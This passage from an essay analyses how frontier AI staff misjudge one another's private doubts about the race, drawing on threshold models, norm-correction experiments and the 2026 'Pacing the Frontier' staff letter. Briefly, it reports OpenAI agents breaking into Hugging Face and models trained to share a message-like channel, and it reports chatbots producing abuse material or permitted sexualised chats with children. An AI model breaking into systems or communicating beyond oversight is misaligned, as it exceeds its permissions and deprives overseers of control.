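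Much of this evidence concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. Sources told The New York Times about similar conversations at Google and Meta, but the messages it quoted came from Anthropic. Mills reported only on Anthropic and OpenAI. Of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases, six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one xAI case, more than 30 current and former data labelers reported that the company's chatbot had produced child sexual abuse material. In another, xAI's safety team raised similar concerns internally, and nobody acted on them. More leaks from one company do not necessarily mean that its staff have more doubts, since they may just know more journalists or trust their managers less.

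Approval can also be hard to interpret. A Meta document leaked in August 2025 permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, and AIWI notes that Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had all approved it. Some of these people may have privately disliked the rule and assumed that the others were content with it. They may equally have thought it was fine, or not read the whole 200-page document.

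There is much less evidence about staff at Chinese developers, who are not eligible for AIWI's survey. Sun spent weeks interviewing people in China and concluded that the country has embraced AI more out of pragmatism than optimism, because people there treat the technology as inevitable and try to adapt. An engineer who shared this general attitude might still think that her employer tests its models too little.

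American companies hesitate to slow down partly because Chinese start-ups have produced competitive models. An American engineer who says that "the Chinese won't stop" is predicting the behavior of people whose private views she has had little chance to learn.

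## Whether revealing private views changes conduct

Suppose a survey showed that most staff at a frontier AI company doubted a risky development practice and had badly underestimated one another's doubt. Publishing the result would correct their mistake, but it might not change what any of them did, because people who learn that their colleagues agree with them may still wait for somebody else to speak up.

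### Who speaks first

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how two groups with nearly identical members can act very differently. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will. Suppose ten employees doubt a release schedule, and their thresholds for objecting are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Ana, whose threshold is 0, objects whatever anyone else does. Ben, whose threshold is 1, then objects too. Two objections are enough for Carla, whose threshold is 2, and the others follow in turn until all ten have objected.

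If Ben's threshold rises from 1 to 2, Ana still objects, but everyone else is waiting for at least two objectors, so nobody joins her. All ten have the same doubts as before, and the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the manager hears one complaint instead of ten. He might reasonably conclude that only one person on his team has doubts.

Kuran explains surprising revolutions with similar thresholds. In his account, a person's threshold depends on how much she dislikes hiding her view and how much pressure she expects if she reveals it. Her colleagues can see neither, so even a perfect survey of private views would not show which of these two teams was about to speak up.

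In Granovetter's model, people act once enough others have acted, whatever those others think. If the second team learned from a survey that all ten members had doubts, Ana would still object alone unless the news lowered somebody's threshold. It might lower Ben's if he had wanted two others to object first because he wasn't sure anyone would back him up. If he wanted two because he thought the manager would fire him and Ana if only they objected, the survey wouldn't lower his threshold.

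A conditional letter might get around this problem. Each employee privately tells an organiser how many others would have to sign with her, and the organiser looks for the largest group whose members would all be satisfied. Here that is the whole team, since each of them would sign alongside nine others. When people speak one at a time, support has to build up from nobody, and it stops at Ana. The organiser starts from all ten and works down, so nobody needs to have a threshold of 1.

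An organiser can also set one minimum for everyone. If she promises to publish the letter only once three people have signed, Ana, Ben and Carla will sign. When the others see three names, the person with a threshold of 3 will add his, and the rest will follow. A minimum of two would fail, because only Ana would sign.

*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that researchers make the same kind of promise about their work. They would pledge to leave capability work for some months if enough of their peers across all the frontier companies pledged the same. The post suggests that researchers with concerns carry on partly because they feel powerless alone. Keeping such a pledge would be much harder than signing a letter, since everyone would have to trust the others to leave on the agreed day.

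Conditional signing lowers the risk of going first, but somebody still has to start the letter and keep the early names secret. *Open letter to the NIH*, which was not about AI, did not identify its organisers because they feared blame and retaliation and preferred to be "members of a large crowd of signatories". An outside organisation can do both jobs for staff who share these concerns.

### What a survey, a letter and a chat make known

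A survey result becomes common knowledge if a manager reads it out to the whole team. If the manager puts it on page 14 of a report instead, a doubter may wonder how many colleagues have read it. Either way, she doesn't know who the other doubters are or whether any of them would support her if she objected.

A letter with 30 names is weaker evidence of how common the doubt is, because another 30 people might agree but not have signed. But everyone can see who the 30 are, and each of them knows that the other 29 have already taken the risk. The signers would also find it awkward to deny the view later.

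A private chat may create common knowledge among its members, but the rest of the team learns nothing from it. A member who resigns and makes the discussion public, as Coxon did, tells outsiders that the view exists but confirms only that one person holds it.

Anonymous signatures add to the total on a public letter, but a researcher with doubts can't tell from them whom to approach. Readers also have to take the organisers' word that the anonymous signers exist and work where they claim to.

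### Experiments that told people the truth

In Saudi Arabia, husbands have typically made the final decision on whether their wives take a job. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (*Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020) recruited about 500 young married men in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of about 30 from the same area. In private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others in the room agreed.

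The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. Each man could choose either a gift card or a service that would help his wife find a job. Of the men who had learned the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other wives. More of the informed men's wives had also been to interviews, and slightly more had found a job outside the home, though that last difference could be due to chance.

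A husband could act on this information alone, and presumably some of the men had held back because they feared what the neighbours would think. An engineer who learns that most of her colleagues think a test is too short can't lengthen it on her own, so the experiment is better evidence about actions she can take without others' agreement, such as raising a concern or refusing to call a colleague alarmist, than about a company's release dates.

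Schroeder and Prentice (1998) tried something similar with new students at Princeton. Some took part in a group discussion of the evidence for pluralistic ignorance about drinking, while others discussed how to make their own decisions when drinking. Four to six months later, those who had discussed pluralistic ignorance reported drinking less. The discussion let students watch one another learn the same fact, so it came closer to creating common knowledge than a leaflet would have. But the students reported their own drinking, and those who had heard that their peers disliked heavy drinking may have been more willing to give a low figure.

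Campaigns aimed at whole colleges have a worse record. *Perception and Reality* (Wechsler et al., 2003) compared 37 American colleges that ran campaigns about how much students really drank with 61 that did not. Drinking at the campaign colleges did not fall significantly on any of seven measures, and it rose on some. Colleges with a growing problem may have been more likely to start a campaign, which could make the campaigns look worse than they were.

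DeJong and colleagues avoided this difficulty by randomly choosing which colleges would run a campaign. In their first trial, at 18 colleges, students drank less where a campaign ran. Their second trial, at 14 other colleges, found no effect, which they called a replication failure. Later analysis suggested that the campaigns were less effective at colleges with more alcohol outlets nearby. Similarly, if a company published its staff's doubts but kept racing its rivals, competitive pressure might outweigh the effect of the new information.

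These campaigns mostly corrected beliefs about how much other students drank, so their failure is weaker evidence about the effect of correcting beliefs about what people privately think. Schroeder and Prentice's discussion and the Saudi experiment are more direct tests of that, but both were much smaller.

In *Misperceptions About Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2022) reviewed research on people's mistaken beliefs about others and found such mistakes in many areas of life. On any given question, the errors tended to lie on one side of the truth, which random guessing would not produce. People also judged members of their own group more accurately than they judged outsiders. If that is true of AI researchers, they should know the views of colleagues at their own company better than those of researchers at a rival.

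Experiments that correct people's mistakes about others' private views can't be summarized by a single success rate, because they measured outcomes ranging from a choice made minutes later to a job application months later, and because journals tend to prefer experiments that worked.

Learning that others will act can make a person less likely to join them. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked students in Hong Kong to guess how many other students planned to join a pro-democracy march in July 2016, then told some of them the true figure. Students who learned they had guessed too low became less likely to march, and those who had guessed too high became more likely to. The students seem to have felt that their presence mattered less at a large march. An engineer who hears that 40 colleagues are going to object might think the same, although Granovetter's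 model assumes that more objectors always make her readier to speak. Her response may depend on whether she mainly fears punishment or mainly wants to avoid the effort.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI staff made their largest public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026. The signers warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They also say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement does not call for development to stop.

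Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, so no employee had to launch it alone. An internet user called akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers on launch day, in a page also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 1,134 signers, with 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. The organisers had probably collected most of these signatures before they published anything. That would have protected the earliest signers much as a conditional letter does, even if nobody had promised them a minimum number of signatures.

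The list gave only an employer for the 267 signers (24 per cent) who chose to remain anonymous. Some may dislike publicity, but others presumably thought it was risky to use their names even when senior colleagues had used theirs.

The total rose to 1,224 within a day and to 1,324 by early August, when the programmer Simon Willison mentioned it on his blog. Only 190 people joined in those first few days, although more than 1,100 signatures should have prompted many more to sign if hundreds of supporters had been waiting for others to go first. Perhaps the organisers had already reached nearly everyone willing to sign, or the anonymous option had already persuaded the timid. Other supporters may have had worries that more signatures wouldn't remove, such as a work visa.

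The letter's mild wording probably attracted signers. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praises it for separating preparation from action, avoiding words such as "pause" and not spelling out the full danger. People could therefore sign it for very different reasons, as shown in the comments akrolsmir copied. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought attempts to pace AI could do more harm than good, but wanted any attempt to follow a careful plan. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

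John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". That is a careful claim about what such a letter can do. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped for more, writing that coordination becomes possible once people at the various companies, and in China and the United States, see that all the others "also think we need to slow this down". But some signers did not think a slowdown was needed, so the letter could not show that they all agreed on this.

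News coverage may have blurred this distinction. In the CNN story *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold reported that the signers had urged the government to slow development. An engineer who read only that story could easily have overestimated how many of her colleagues wanted to slow down.

The letter also fits the view that concern is known but competition outweighs it. Its signers treat the race as the main obstacle, and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic commented that "we can't do this unless everyone does". Tools that let companies slow down together would change what each stands to lose in the two games between companies, and they could be useful even if engineers judged their colleagues' views correctly.

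### A floor under support

Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures from each company on the evening of 28 July with its number of staff on LinkedIn. His figures, quoted by thezvi, show that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because he counted every signer from Google, including those outside DeepMind.

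If all the signers were sincere, at least 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff supported the request. The true share could be almost 100 per cent, because supporters may not have seen the letter, may never sign petitions or may have feared the consequences. Support at DeepMind would be about 4 per cent if half of all supporters there signed, and 38 per cent if only one in 20 did.

In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) writes that he signed the statement because he agrees with it, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He is an engineer at Google, whose chief executive did not sign. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei and several other founders signed. A junior employee there could have signed to please them and, more importantly, had little reason to fear punishment for agreeing with her chief executive. Anthropic's larger share of signatures might therefore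 partly reflect that its staff felt safe signing, not only that they were worried. It also doesn't show how many of them would sign a letter asking Anthropic to delay its own next model.

Signatures also don't show what staff had believed about one another. Suppose half of a company's staff privately supported the request and a tenth signed. Their prediction gap would be −30 points if they had guessed beforehand that 20 per cent would support it, and +20 if they had guessed 70 per cent, but the same people might have signed in either case. thezvi concluded from the letter that support was stronger than "we thought", but he is an outside commentator, and staff who had discussed the subject in private chats may have been much less surprised.

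The organisers could have asked each signer to guess how many colleagues agreed with the statement. But this would still have missed everyone who declined to sign, who may have felt the most alone.

### What followed the letter

On 21 July, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The break-in may well have led more people to sign. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in his comment on the letter.

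OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but this is poor evidence that the letter changed any executive's mind. OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". On the day of the letter, Sam Altman said in a podcast interview that companies might have to pace development so that society could adapt. He was reacting to the Hugging Face incident, which he said had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

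In June, before the letter, Anthropic had asked the leading companies to consider a coordinated pause, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, and it cited its own research from that month when it endorsed the letter. Many of the signers at Anthropic were therefore publicly agreeing with a position their employer had already taken.

Among other companies, Meta declined to comment to CNN. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found no support from Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, or from their companies' official accounts.

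By mid-September Hassabis and Musk had agreed with Amodei's essay favouring a slower pace. The letter may have made this easier for them by showing that more than a thousand AI staff, including several at Google, supported something similar. But Coxon had resigned four days before the essay appeared, and more details of the Hugging Face incident had come out over the summer. In a later post, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi writes that many people became far more alarmed as they learned more, including that OpenAI had spent months training models that shared what amounted to a message board.

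In a September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the state lawmakers who led the writing of three AI safety laws also called on frontier companies to agree among themselves on how to pace development. They wrote of initiatives "to pace the frontier", wording they may have borrowed from the letter, but they might have made the same demand in other words if nobody had signed it.

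None of these events shows a company giving up a risky development practice because its staff learned of one another's doubts. The closest case is OpenAI's pause in training, which Altman attributed to the hack.

A company could find out more by copying the Saudi experiment. Many of its staff probably don't know what share of their colleagues signed the letter. The company could ask everyone to guess, tell a random half the answer, and count how many people in each half raised a concern over the next six months. Both halves would have seen the same news, so a difference between them would be hard to attribute to Hugging Face. Some people would pass the figure on to colleagues in the other half, which would make any effect look smaller than it was.

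### When disclosure strengthens the practice

Publishing private views could also reveal less doubt than the doubters expected. Suppose only 20 members of the team of 100 doubt the schedule, but team members guess on average that 35 do. Some of the 15 who object in meetings speak up because they believe at least 30 colleagues agree with them. They may stop once they see the true figure, and a manager who used to respond to their arguments can now reply that 80 per cent of the team is content with the schedule.

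People who like the schedule may also become bolder. Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, ran an experiment in which they offered to donate to an anti-immigration organisation on each participant's behalf. Among participants given no special information, 54 per cent accepted if their choice was private but only 34 per cent if they thought others might learn of it. This difference disappeared among those who had first read that Donald Trump was sure to win their state. The news made people more willing to express a view they already held. Engineers who had kept quiet about finding safety tests tedious might respond similarly to a survey showing that most of their colleagues agreed.

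Learning what others do can also make careful people less careful, bringing them closer to the average. Schultz and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, told Californian households how much electricity their neighbours used. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less increased their use, unless the message also included a smiling face to show approval. Similarly, a team that tests its models for four weeks might shorten its testing if it learned that other teams take two.

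If most of the staff do accept the schedule, doubters who find that out are better informed, and some of them may have stayed silent or spoken up for the wrong reasons. Someone who wants the practice to end would still count the outcome as a failure.

Organisers can avoid an embarrassing result by publishing a letter only if it gets a minimum number of signatures, an option that survey designers give up if they promise to publish whatever they find. But if letters circulate on ten teams and only two get enough signatures, readers will hear only about those two and may overestimate how common doubt is.
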